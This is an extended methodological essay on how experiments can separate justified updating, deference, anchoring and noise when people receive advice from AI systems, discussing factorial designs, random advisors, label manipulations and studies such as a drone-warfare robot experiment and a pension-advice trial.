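Splitting the effect into 4 points from arguments and 3 points from the bare assertion does not show how much of it is justified updating and how much is deference. The arguments may be bad, and someone who knows that the advisor is well informed has some reason to update on its word alone.

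The parts also need not add up. Many arguments rest on facts that the reader can't check, so trust in the advisor may multiply their effect. Suppose the researcher adds two groups who get the same assertion or the same arguments from an advisor they trust half as much, and that this halves all movement beyond the 2 points from an unrelated chat:

| | Bare assertion | Scripted arguments | Effect of arguments |
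|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted advisor | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Half-trusted advisor | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Effect of trust | 1.5 | 3.5 | |

If the effects were additive, arguments from the half-trusted advisor would move people by 3.5 + 4 = 7.5 points, not 5.5. Arguments add 4 points or 2 depending on who makes them, and trust adds 1.5 points or 3.5 depending on whether there are arguments, so a researcher can't subtract a single fixed effect for either.

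This is a factorial design, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another. The researcher can test additivity directly by checking whether arguments have the same effect in both rows. The original five groups could not have revealed the problem because none of them got arguments from an advisor they distrusted.

Medical researchers rely on the same kind of subtraction when they compare a drug with a placebo. They can test whether the subtraction works with a balanced placebo design, in which people receive either the drug or a placebo and are told, truly or falsely, which one they are getting. *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects* (Lund, Vase and colleagues, 2014) used this design with a local anaesthetic and painful injections into the jaw muscle. The effect of the drug given secretly plus the effect of a placebo came to 6,279 units of pain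 relief, but the drug given openly produced only 5,455.

*Drug\*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation* (Hammami, Hammami and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite with hydroxyzine, which causes drowsiness. The separate effects added up to 99 units of drowsiness, but the total effect was 140. Lund and colleagues' result was only just statistically significant, so it may not be reliable. Still, the two experiments give little reason to assume that effects add up, or that the error always goes in one direction.

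In a factorial experiment by Jones and colleagues, students received advice on five questions from an AI assistant that was either right on all of the first four or wrong on all of them. Some students had a conversation with the assistant, and others saw a one-line hint that gave only its answer. On the fifth question, the assistant always contradicted a correct answer that the student was very sure of. Among students who learned the right answer after each question, 67% of those in conversations switched their answer if the assistant had been right on the first four, compared with 21% if it had been wrong. With hints, the shares were 25% and 6%.

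Whether those effects add up depends on the scale. A good record raised the rate of switching by 46 percentage points in conversations and 19 with hints, as if conversation multiplied its effect. But a good record multiplied the odds of switching by about 7.6 in conversations and 5.2 with hints, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Jones and colleagues had planned to use odds, so they found no interaction in their main test. They only just found one in a secondary test, on changes in confidence. With only about 50 students in each group, the main test could have missed a moderate interaction.

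In the invented example too, halving trust halves the movement beyond 2 points in both columns, so the interaction disappears if the researcher compares ratios. Researchers should therefore choose the scale in advance, based on what they want to know. To estimate how many people an AI would mislead, they need percentage points, because these translate directly into numbers of people.

### Is a null advisor necessary?

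None of the groups in the example met a null advisor. It might seem that the researcher therefore has no way to separate deference from justified updating. The argument goes like this:

1. Observed movement towards an advisor mixes justified updating and deference.
2. If advice is informative, some movement towards it is justified.
3. If advice is uninformative, no movement towards it is justified.
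4. So movement towards uninformative advice is deference, and separating deference from justified updating requires a null advisor.

The third premise is false when participants have good reason to think random figures come from a competent AI. To make it true, researchers have to tell participants the advice is worthless or give them enough feedback to find out.

Telling participants that the advice is random changes what the experiment measures. Someone who should give a competent AI's advice a weight of 0.36 might give it 0.6 because they think the AI is almost infallible. If they learn that the advisor's figures are random, they may ignore them completely. The experiment would then find no deference in a person who defers heavily to the real AI.

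As a compromise, the researcher can truthfully tell participants that the advice might be random. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of two-option questions and the researcher replaces half of its answers with coin flips. Participants who know this should treat each recommendation as 65% likely to be right (half of 80% plus half of 50%), and the researcher can look for participants who rely on it as though it were 80% likely to be right. However, the warning itself may reduce trust. *Interaction between drug and placebo effects* raises a similar problem with drug trials, where people who know they have only a 50% chance of getting the drug may show a smaller placebo effect.

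Language models create another difficulty for the third premise because they can give good reasons for an answer chosen at random. Those reasons may be informative even though the choice of answer is not. Jones and colleagues found signs of this in the first four questions of their factorial experiment, among students who got no feedback. In conversations, the assistant persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for a right answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. With bare hints, the figures were 25% for right answers and 32% for wrong ones.

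People seem to have learned something from the arguments that they couldn't get from the answer alone, although differences in trust may have contributed, since each student heard either only right or only wrong answers in these rounds. A random advisor that gives reasons can therefore justify some change in people's answers, even if everyone knows it chose its side at random. To make the advice fully uninformative, researchers would have to remove the reasons or replace them with empty ones.

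#### Anchoring and noise

People can move towards a number without deferring to it, even when they know it is worthless. Collins describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people watched a wheel of numbers stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries that belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The numbers on the wheel differed by 55 and the answers by 20, a pass-through of 0.36, although nobody had given any advice.

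Advice seems to anchor people too. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, found that people moved towards advice even when the researchers had introduced it as useless. The effect remained after accounting for people's deliberate use of the advice, and the anchoring did not depend on how good the advice was. If that is right, some of the movement towards good advice is also anchoring, rather than deference or justified updating.

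Researchers can estimate anchoring by showing another group the same number without an advisor, for instance on a wheel. If people move 6 points towards useless advice and 4 towards the wheel's number, at most about 2 points can be deference, and some of those may come from wanting to please the researcher. This is harder with two-option questions. Collins points out that researchers can't tell from how often people disagree with an AI whether those people are adjusting from an anchor or accepting the AI's answer unless they see a clear reason not to.

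Random variation in people's answers also produces apparent movement toward the advice. Someone whose forecasts average 100 might write 110 the first time. If the random advice is spread evenly around 100, it will more often fall below 110 than above it, and so will this person's second forecast. On average, such people seem to follow the advisor even if they ignore it.

Jones and colleagues allow for chance switching on two-option questions by assuming that someone with confidence c in their first answer (from 0 to 1) would switch with probability (1 − c)/2. The expected rate was 40% in their first experiment, where people answered a question they were unsure of, and about 3% in the factorial experiment, so a switch rate of 45% would be unremarkable in the first but a very large effect in the second. But the formula is an assumption, since an unsure person may well give the same answer twice.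 Researchers could measure chance switching directly by having a no-contact group answer twice.

#### Other ways to separate the effects

A null advisor is also not always required, because other designs can identify parts of the effect without one. For example, researchers can use known accuracies that participants have good reason to believe to calculate how far participants should move toward the AI's advice. Any movement beyond that benchmark estimates deference to the real AI, which no null advisor can measure directly.

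The benchmark has to describe how people should respond, and a model that predicts behaviour well may not do that. Kovach and colleagues compared several models of how people revised their estimates after AI recommendations. A rule with one adjustable parameter, in which people move part of the way to the nearest belief that agrees with the recommendation, predicted average revisions better than a version of Bayes' rule with three. The rule's predictive accuracy doesn't show that those revisions are justified.

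Studies that change only the label on identical content don't need a benchmark. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants judged the same content, some of it containing logical fallacies, labelled as written by a human, an AI or both, or with no label. Overall ratings most clearly favoured the content labelled as human-written. Because the words were the same, the quality of the reasoning can't explain the difference.

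But a label can change several beliefs at once. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) shows that calling an imaginary country "a democracy" also changes where people think it is. Similarly, "written by an AI" might suggest that nobody has checked the text, and that could be a good reason to discount it. A difference in how people respond to different labels therefore doesn't isolate their trust in AI itself, and some of that difference may be justified.

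Dafoe and colleagues recommend asking participants about these background beliefs to see whether they differ between groups. Telling people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't help, and specifying background details fixed only beliefs about those details and closely related ones. Describing a situation in which chance had decided the feature of interest worked better. An advice study could adapt this by telling participants that a lottery had assigned each question to a human or an AI, so that nobody would think the AI had been given only the easy ones.

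Researchers can also assign the content of the advice at random. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products. Each then saw one of two AI recommendations, a conservative portfolio C or an aggressive portfolio A, and could revise their choice. Choi and colleagues gave every portfolio p a position on the line between the two:

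position = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|²

Here A, C and p are lists of eleven percentages, and the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The conservative recommendation has position 0 and the aggressive one has position 1. After adjustment for people's starting portfolios, the two groups' final positions differed by 0.37, so about 37% of the difference in advice showed up in their final portfolios.

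Regression to the mean and changes of mood can't explain this result, because they should affect both groups equally. But the 37% combines justified updating, deference and anchoring. Participants had some reason to think an AI could do the task, and the recommended percentages were on the screen while they entered their own. Adding a short explanation raised pass-through from 0.32 to 0.41, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests people were responding mainly to the recommendation itself, although the explanations were brief and everyone could already see the data on the products.

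#### What a null advisor identifies

Random advice presented as genuine shows how far people move because of the advisor's apparent credentials and because a recommendation is on the screen. To estimate deference from that movement, researchers have to subtract the effects of anchoring and noise, as well as any movement the credentials justified. Calculating the justified movement requires the kind of model that the random advisor was supposed to replace.

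Researchers can avoid that calculation by telling participants that the advice is useless. They then measure how far people move towards the advised number, subtract how far people move towards the same number when it doesn't come from an advisor, and treat the remainder as deference. This assumes that participants believed the disclosure, that the number anchored both groups equally, and that neither group was trying harder to please the researcher. It also measures deference only to an advisor that people know to be worthless. Applying the result to a competent AI requires assuming that people defer no more to an advisor with a good reputation, which is doubtful if some of them treat a good AI as infallible.

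## Giving random or useless advice

Researchers who give participants worthless advice can either let them think it is genuine or tell them it is worthless. Either way, the researchers must take some care to ensure that the advice adds nothing to what participants already know about the right answer.

### Building a random advisor

For a question with two options, the simplest method is to flip a coin for each recommendation, but this leaves the number of disagreements to chance. With 12 questions, about 7% of participants would have three disagreements or fewer, which is too few to learn much about when they change their answers. A researcher can instead wait for the participant's first answer to each question and have the advisor disagree on exactly six of the 12. Because the disagreements don't depend on whether the participant was right, the advisor is still right half the time.

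The advisor should disagree on half the questions. If it agreed 80% of the time with participants who were right 72% of the time, it would be right on 63% of questions just by repeating their answers. Participants would learn nothing from it, but anyone who checked its record would think it was fairly good. Researchers should also shuffle the questions and the order of agreements and disagreements. Otherwise the disagreements might always fall on the hardest questions or come late, when participants are tired.

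For numerical estimates, flipping a coin for the direction of the advice also cancels out the random variation that can make people seem to follow an advisor they ignore. If someone whose forecasts average 100 happens to write 110 the first time, their second forecast will tend to drop back by 10. If the coin puts the advice at either 140 or 80, that drop is as likely to be away from the advice as towards it. (This works only if the researcher keeps the negative weights.)

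Withholding the right answers stops participants from discovering that the advisor is useless. It also makes the task more like many real decisions, where people don't find out whether they were right until months later, or never do. If researchers do give feedback, they are partly studying how fast people learn, and the advisor's influence will probably fade over the rounds.

Researchers can claim a false accuracy for the advisor, describe it vaguely, or admit that it is random. A vague description such as "a program will suggest an answer" avoids an outright lie about accuracy, but participants will supply their own expectations. Researchers should ask about these before the first question, to work out how far each person had reason to move toward the advice. Misleading participants is also an ethical problem, which researchers have to weigh against what they expect to learn.

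### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a random advisor in a simulation of drone warfare. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot, the random advisor, gave its own answer, and participants answered and rated their confidence again. Finally, they chose whether to fire a missile.

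The robot disagreed in half the rounds, in a fixed order, regardless of who was right. The photographs came in random order, and participants never learned the right answers. The researchers introduced the robot as a partner that would give an independent assessment. It told participants that it was programmed to process images of this kind, which was untrue, and it turned towards the pictures as if looking at them. It also agreed with every participant's answer in a practice round. But it warned them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs.

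In the first experiment, 135 students worked with either a life-sized robot or a projection of one, and the results did not detectably differ between the two. Students kept their answer 98.8% of the time when the robot agreed with them and reversed it 58.3% of the time when it disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but after a disagreement only 53.8% of their final answers were right.

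That fall of 18 percentage points applies only to the rounds with a disagreement. Because participants almost never changed their answer after an agreement, their accuracy over all 12 rounds must have fallen by about half as much, to roughly 63%.

We can use these averages to estimate whether participants followed the robot indiscriminately. Let x be the share of right first answers that they reversed after a disagreement, and y the share of wrong ones. If 72.1% of first answers were right in these rounds too, then

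0.721x + 0.279y = 0.583 (answers reversed)

0.721(1 − x) + 0.279y = 0.538 (final answers right)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.721(2x − 1) = 0.045, so x is about 0.53 and y about 0.72. Out of 1,000 disagreements, the numbers would be:

| First answer | Total | Reversed | Kept | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 721 | 383 | 338 | 338 |
| Wrong | 279 | 200 | 79 | 200 |
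| All | 1,000 | 583 | 417 | 538 |

Participants reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they could still partly tell the two apart. If they had reversed both kinds at the same rate, only 46% of their final answers would have been right. This ability must have come from their own memory of the pictures, since the robot's answers contained no information. Their initial confidence fits this explanation, averaging 66 for answers they kept and 49 for answers they reversed.

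Holbrook and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 423 American adults and three virtual robots. The first was the humanoid from the first experiment, and the second was a plain machine with cameras that spoke the same lines. The third looked like the second but spoke only during the introduction, then gave its answers in a text box. Participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when the first robot disagreed, 68.9% when the second did, and 65.1% when the third did.

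The two talkative robots commented on every choice, for instance by thanking participants for changing their minds. Removing the comments reduced reversals by only about 3 percentage points, so this kind of social pressure seems to explain few of the reversals. Participants may still have wanted to please the researchers, which the comparison doesn't test.

Across the three robots, participants reversed 67.3% of their answers after a disagreement, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The same calculation implies that they reversed 70% of their right answers and only 62% of their wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues report a regression in which participants reversed wrong answers more readily than right ones. Both can be true only if first answers were right more than 75% of the time in the rounds with a disagreement, compared with 65% overall. A gap that large is very unlikely to arise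 by chance. The calculation is therefore unreliable for the second experiment, and its results for the first are best treated as approximate. Publishing the counts in the table above would avoid this problem, and since Holbrook and colleagues' data are public, anyone can check theirs.

#### Was it unreasonable to follow the robot?

Holbrook and colleagues call the participants' behaviour overtrust, which is correct given the robot's true accuracy. People should switch only to an advisor more accurate than they are, but these participants were right 72% of the time and were switching to advice that was only as accurate as a coin flip.

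But participants didn't know that the robot's answers were random. Suppose they expected it to be right 85% of the time. After a disagreement, a typical participant's own answer would have had only a 31% chance of being right, and switching would have been sensible unless they had been more than 85% sure beforehand. By this standard, participants who reversed 58% of their answers might have switched too rarely.

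An expectation of 85% seems plausible. The task was to remember which symbol had appeared on a briefly shown picture, which is hard for a person and easy for a computer with a camera. In the second experiment, participants gave the robot's ability at the task an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, and their own 2.9.

Holbrook and colleagues point out that participants had some grounds for suspicion, because the robot admitted it could be wrong and then disagreed half the time. The admission is some evidence, although a competent and honest advisor might say the same. The disagreements were weak evidence, because a good robot would also have disagreed with people who were often wrong. A robot that was right 85% of the time would have disagreed in about four of the 12 rounds, and a robot that answered by coin flip would have been only 1.8 times as likely to disagree in six. Someone who began 90%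 sure that the robot was the accurate one should still have been 83% sure at the end.

The experiment therefore shows how much damage a bad advisor can do when people trust it and get no feedback. This matters for anyone considering such a system for military use. The experiment doesn't show how much of the switching was deference, because much of it may have been a reasonable response to a false description.

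Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were also more likely to follow it. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people trusted its competence and weren't merely conforming. However, participants gave these ratings after the 12 rounds, so those who had followed the robot may have rated it highly to make sense of what they had done. Asking participants beforehand how accurate they expected the robot to be would have been more informative.

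#### Adding a competent advisor

Holbrook and colleagues had no group with a competent robot, so they couldn't test whether people respond to the quality of advice. Even with such a group, simply comparing the two groups' switch rates would be misleading, because a competent advisor mostly disagrees with people when they are wrong, which is when they are most willing to switch.

Based on estimates from the first experiment, participants would have been right in only 31% of their disagreements with an 85%-accurate robot, compared with 72% for the random robot. If they still reversed 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, their switch rate would rise from 58% to 66%, even though they trusted the competent robot no more than the random one. Comparing the groups separately for right and wrong first answers removes most of this difference.

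### Advice that participants know is useless

People move towards advice even when researchers have told them it is worthless. Schultze (2010), in *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (roughly, "The overuse of invalid advice"), gave people numbers that supposedly came from a computer's random number generator and had no validity. They did not ignore the numbers completely. Schultze and colleagues found the same in the four later experiments in which they introduced advice as useless. The same person could therefore underuse a good advisor and overuse a worthless one.

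In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler (2019) investigated how much of this movement depends on thinking of a number as advice. In four experiments, they presented the same figures either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. People gave the anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still shifted their final judgements. People's confidence was related to how much they used the advice but not to how much they used the anchors, which suggests that they didn't regard the anchors as information. Describing the advisor as a human or a computer made no difference.

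Participants' movement towards an arbitrary number isn't social, because the number has no expertise to respect and comes from no advisor whose feelings they could hurt. Researchers therefore need to subtract this movement when they estimate deference.

Starting an estimate from a nearby number can also be sensible, because the numbers people come across while thinking about a question are often relevant to it. Collins gives the example of someone deciding what to offer for a four-bedroom house who starts from the price of the three-bedroom house next door. This approach fails when an experimenter has chosen the number at random.

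#### When do random numbers have an effect?

Some random numbers have no detectable effect on people's valuations. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) reports an experiment in which 316 people in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. Participants said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then stated the lowest price they would accept. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised this minimum by about 2 cents (95% confidence interval −10 to +14 cents). The pass-through was therefore 0.02, compared with 0.36 in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment.

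Ioannidis and colleagues then compared their result with earlier experiments in which people made decisions with real consequences. Anchors had a clear effect when participants could have thought the number was informative, and none when it was transparently random. In one earlier study, about a third of participants thought an anchor was informative even though it was based on digits from their own social security number. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that people who seem anchored may be mistaking an irrelevant number for a relevant one.

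If the same is true of advice, some of the movement towards "useless" advice may come from people who don't fully believe it is useless. A few such people could make the average movement positive even if everyone else ignored the advice. Schultze also thought part of the explanation was that people misjudged the advice's validity.

The wine experiment's result may not generalise far. A selling price is partly a matter of taste, whereas most advice experiments ask about facts. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel was visibly random too, but it had a large effect on factual estimates. The evidence on transparently random prices comes from only two papers, one of them by Ioannidis and colleagues. For factual questions, researchers should measure the effect themselves. Having participants roll the dice is a good way to do this because it leaves little room for suspicion.

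#### How anchoring works

The oldest explanation of anchoring is that people start at the number they have seen, adjust in steps towards a plausible answer, and stop too soon. If so, people in a hurry should end up closer to the number. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. Time pressure had no detectable effect on anchoring in any of them.

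A rival explanation is that a number brings to mind facts consistent with it, so a high figure for a river's length makes people think of reasons the river might be long. This is close to Schultze's other explanation for why people use worthless advice. Röseler and colleagues report that later experiments have falsified this account too. They still favour an explanation based on some kind of adjustment, perhaps one in which people move back and forth, but nobody has established how anchoring works.

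The effect also depends heavily on how people answer. When participants typed in river lengths, their estimates averaged 1,567 km higher after high numbers than after low ones, although the two sets of rivers were about equally long. Results were mixed when people answered on a visual scale. When they chose between two options, there was no detectable effect, but that study had only 60 participants and could have missed a modest one.

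The numbers in these studies weren't useless, however. In the river study, participants were correctly told whether the real length was above or below the number. Another of the four studies presented the number as a previous participant's answer, which Röseler and colleagues acknowledge makes it similar to an advice experiment. Part of what the studies measured as anchoring may therefore have been reasonable use of information.

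For these reasons, a researcher can't simply subtract a published anchoring effect from the results of a new advice study. The study needs its own anchoring group, which sees the same questions and numbers as the advice group and answers in the same way. The researcher should also subtract group averages rather than individual scores. Rebholz, Röseler and Groß compared anchoring, advice taking and hindsight bias, and found that measures of how susceptible each person is to them differ considerably in reliability. Subtracting one person's anchoring score from their advice score could therefore produce mostly noise.

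The subtraction may also need a large sample. Suppose people give a weight of 0.40 to figures from a competent AI, 0.15 to the same figures when they know them to be random advice, and 0.10 to the same figures produced by dice. If weights vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, a study needs about 23 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.40 and 0.15. It needs about 560 per group to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 0.15 and 0.10, which is the possible deference to a worthless advisor. A typical advice experiment would probably find no significant difference, and researchers might wrongly conclude that there was no deference.

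### Assigning one of two real recommendations

Researchers can also measure influence without giving worthless advice, by randomly assigning each participant one of two real recommendations. For their pension experiment, Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o the same table of investment products 100 times each and used each model's most common answer as a recommendation. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio was more aggressive, with 30% of the money in one very risky product, compared with 5% in GPT-4o's. Its expected return was 3.1 percentage points higher, and its volatility was 6.3 points higher.

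Participants knew only that an AI system had produced the recommendation. They could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won, depending on how their choice performed in a simulation.

To estimate pass-through from the portfolios' positions between the conservative recommendation (0) and the aggressive one (1), Choi and colleagues fitted the equation

final position = α + ρ × first position + β₁A + β₂R + β₃AR

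where A is 1 for people who saw the aggressive recommendation and R is 1 for people who also saw a short explanation. Pass-through is β₁ without the explanation and β₁ + β₃ with it, so the average is β₁ + β₃/2. The 95% confidence interval around the average of 0.37 runs from 0.30 to 0.43. Because the assignment was random, simply comparing the two groups' final positions would also be unbiased. Including the first position makes the estimate more precise, because it removes differences between people that existed before they saw any advice.

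The standard errors give a range of about −0.04 to 0.22 for the effect of adding the explanation. The explanation may have done nothing or raised pass-through by more than half, so the result is weak evidence that explanations don't matter.

The AI's recommendations mainly changed how much risk participants took. About 39% of the difference in expected return between the recommendations carried over to final portfolios, as did about 34% of the difference in volatility. The two groups' portfolios did not differ detectably in Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk.

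#### Pass-through and weight of advice

Choi and colleagues also calculated each person's weight of advice. About 81% of participants changed their portfolio, and these people moved an average of 51% of the way to the recommendation. With everyone else counted as zero, the average weight was 0.41, slightly above the pass-through of 0.37.

The two measures would be equal if everyone moved the same fraction of the way toward whichever recommendation they saw. But Schultze and colleagues found that the weight people give to advice depends on how far it is from their initial position. Suppose someone starts at 0.2 and would move 60% of the way to the conservative recommendation at 0, ending at 0.08, but only 30% of the way to the aggressive one at 1, ending at 0.44. Their average weight would be 0.45, but the pass-through would be 0.44 − 0.08 = 0.36. Pass-through better indicates what would happen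 if a company replaced one model with the other, while the weight of advice describes how individuals revise their positions.

Incomplete pass-through doesn't mean that people were weighing the advice carefully. After the task, 27% of participants thought that their first portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, and only 3% were right. Those who were mistaken about this closed about 14% of the distance to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. (Some may have formed this opinion afterwards to justify having ignored the advice.)

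#### What pass-through identifies

Comparing two recommendations removes any change that would have happened whichever one people saw. For example, in Choi and colleagues' study, participants' portfolios moved 0.11 closer to the recommendation they had seen, but also about 0.03 closer to the one they hadn't. When Choi and colleagues analysed changes product by product, they found that people responded only to the recommendation they had seen.

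The comparison also removes any influence that the two recommendations shared. Both spread the money over at least seven products, and if this encouraged everyone to diversify, pass-through would not capture that effect. Choi and colleagues can't tell whether this happened because they had no group that revised without advice.

To estimate how much of the pass-through is anchoring, a researcher could show two more groups the same portfolios and tell them a lottery had picked the percentages. If pass-through were 0.10 in these groups, anchoring could explain about 0.10 of the original 0.37. The other 0.27 would depend on people believing the portfolio was an AI's advice.

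Some of that 0.27 would be justified, depending on how reliable participants had reason to think the AI was. They didn't know that GPT-4o had given its recommended portfolio in only 16 of 100 identical requests, or GPT-4 Turbo in only 32, or that another model, given the same table, had recommended a very different portfolio. These facts are good reasons to give either recommendation less weight. A researcher could tell half the participants about them and see whether pass-through falls. If it didn't, this would suggest deference, unless people had already been giving the advice too little weight.

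## Using scripted advisors

A script lets the researcher set the exact content, length, confidence and delay of each message. Two groups can then get messages that differ in only one respect, such as the name at the top. A live language model writes something different for each participant, so its messages vary in ways the researcher didn't choose.

Live models can also fail to respond, and they can abandon a position that a fixed script would keep. In the first experiment of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, the AI tool didn't respond to about 10% of requests. The researchers repeated the experiment with three recorded answers to each question, and everyone who asked for advice got one of them. Jones and colleagues instructed their models to argue for an assigned answer and never abandon it, but the models abandoned it in 4% of conversations, nearly all of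 them ones where the assigned answer was wrong. In those 4%, the model persuaded only 8% of the people who had disagreed with it, compared with 71% otherwise. This made the case for wrong answers a little weaker on average.

A scripted advisor can't respond to what the participant says. Someone who raises an objection gets the next prepared paragraph and may conclude that the advisor isn't listening. Full scripts therefore suit advice that people would normally receive as a single statement, such as a number or a short recommendation. To study conversations, researchers usually fix only the advisor's label, its position or its record of right and wrong answers, and let a live model generate the messages. They could also show participants the messages a live model sent to someone else, which would keep the arguments but remove any tailoring to the participant.

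### The same words under different labels

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments with 1,500 participants, who estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice, and then estimated again. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm that had learned from 5,000 pictures, and others that it was the average estimate of a crowd of 5,000 people.

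In the first experiment, the advice was always the true number. People gave it 0.11 more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than a crowd, and this gap was about 0.04 wider for hard photographs. In the second experiment, each participant saw both labels, and the average gap was 0.07, mostly because of the hard photographs. In the third, half of the advice was double the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, by 0.11 when it was labeled as the crowd's and by more than 0.14 when it was labeled as the algorithm's.

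These differences could reflect participants' guesses about accuracy rather than deference. The descriptions didn't say how accurate either source was, and it's reasonable to expect an algorithm to count a large crowd better than people do. In the first experiment, giving the algorithm more weight also made people more accurate, because its advice was always right.

Labeling the advice "algorithmic" also made participants more confident in their own first guesses and quicker on each problem over the course of the first experiment, although the groups had not differed detectably on the first question. First answers on later questions are therefore not a clean baseline, and researchers should check whether the label effect also appears on the first question.

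Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave participants identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI, and told them in both cases that the advisor was 80% accurate. Participants changed their answers more often for the AI when dating paintings, recognising cities or guessing incomes from census data, and more often for the human when detecting sarcasm. This matched their beliefs about who was better at each task. When they changed an answer, they used the advice in much the same way under either label. The difference in how often they changed their answers is harder to justify than the difference Bogert and colleagues found, because both advisors had the same stated accuracy, although participants may have doubted the 80% figure.

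The direction of the label effect also varies across other studies. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people rated ChatGPT's advice as less effective and recommended following it less when they knew its source than when they thought another online worker had written it. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, which used sports assessments around the 2024 Olympics, people were more confident after seeing information labelled as AI than as expert. Researchers can't assume that an AI label always raises or always lowers trust, so they should ask participants who they think is better at the task.

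#### Chatbots presented as people

Researchers have also varied how they label the advisor in whole conversations. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The language model GPT-4o then argued against it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no detectable difference between the labels.

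The "expert" label didn't convince everyone that they were talking to a person. In comments Boissin and colleagues collected afterwards, 45% of this group clearly referred to a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) also reports that a chatbot was about equally persuasive whether it identified itself as a human or an AI, both immediately and after five weeks.

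In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), participants debated a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with Claude Sonnet 4. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when the chatbot was labeled as an AI and by about 13 when it was labeled as a human.

However, Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people from the human-label group who doubted they were talking to a human, which left about 180. Nobody in the AI-label group could fail this check. We can estimate the effect of the exclusions by adding the 87 back. If their confidence fell by 7 points, as it did in the AI-label group, the average drop in the human-label group would be about 11 points, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 6 points to 4. If their confidence didn't change, the gap would be less than 2 points. The human-label group also got a backstory and artificial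 delays, so the label wasn't the only difference. The result is some reason to think that labels can matter in conversations, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

#### Disclosing the purpose of the advice

An unlabelled chatbot isn't a substitute for one that people believe is human. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and by 13.1 points with it. But the notice gave participants almost no new information, because 98–99% of them in every group knew they had talked to an AI.

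A third group saw the same notice and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and a directive to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. Similarly, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who saw its treatments rated the model less persuasive.

Learning that an advisor has hidden instructions to persuade you is a good reason to trust its unverified facts less. The extra movement in the other two groups may therefore have been unwarranted given the chatbot's true purpose, but those participants didn't know that purpose, so they weren't necessarily deferring to it. Some people who saw the instructions may also have become too suspicious and dismissed good evidence.

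A study of the effects of a law requiring AI labels should use no label as its baseline. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) argues this for written messages, on the grounds that human-written messages would carry no label under most proposals. A study of whether people respond differently to humans and machines needs a baseline chatbot that participants think is human.

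#### Wording as a label

The wording of advice can also suggest who wrote it. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) compares the same financial advice written in the styles of an AI, a professional planner and an online forum, with the facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning kept constant. Of the 285 American adults who took part, those who saw no labels rated the planner's style above the AI's on 8 of 10 measures. An "expert" label raised the AI-style text's ratings for overall quality and fit to the situation.

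Researchers who label text as human when it sounds like ChatGPT may therefore be testing how people react to the mismatch as well as to the label. They can check for this by pairing each label with more than one writing style. Kapadia and colleagues measured only ratings and intentions, so their results don't show how much style affects final answers.

### A preset record of right and wrong advice

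Researchers can let participants experience an advisor's reliability instead of describing it to them. Jones and colleagues did this in four experiments that used two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants first answered 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then received advice on five of the questions and answered those again.

On the first four of these questions, Jones and colleagues controlled how often the advisor argued for the right answer. They chose two questions the participant had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. On the fifth, the advisor always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

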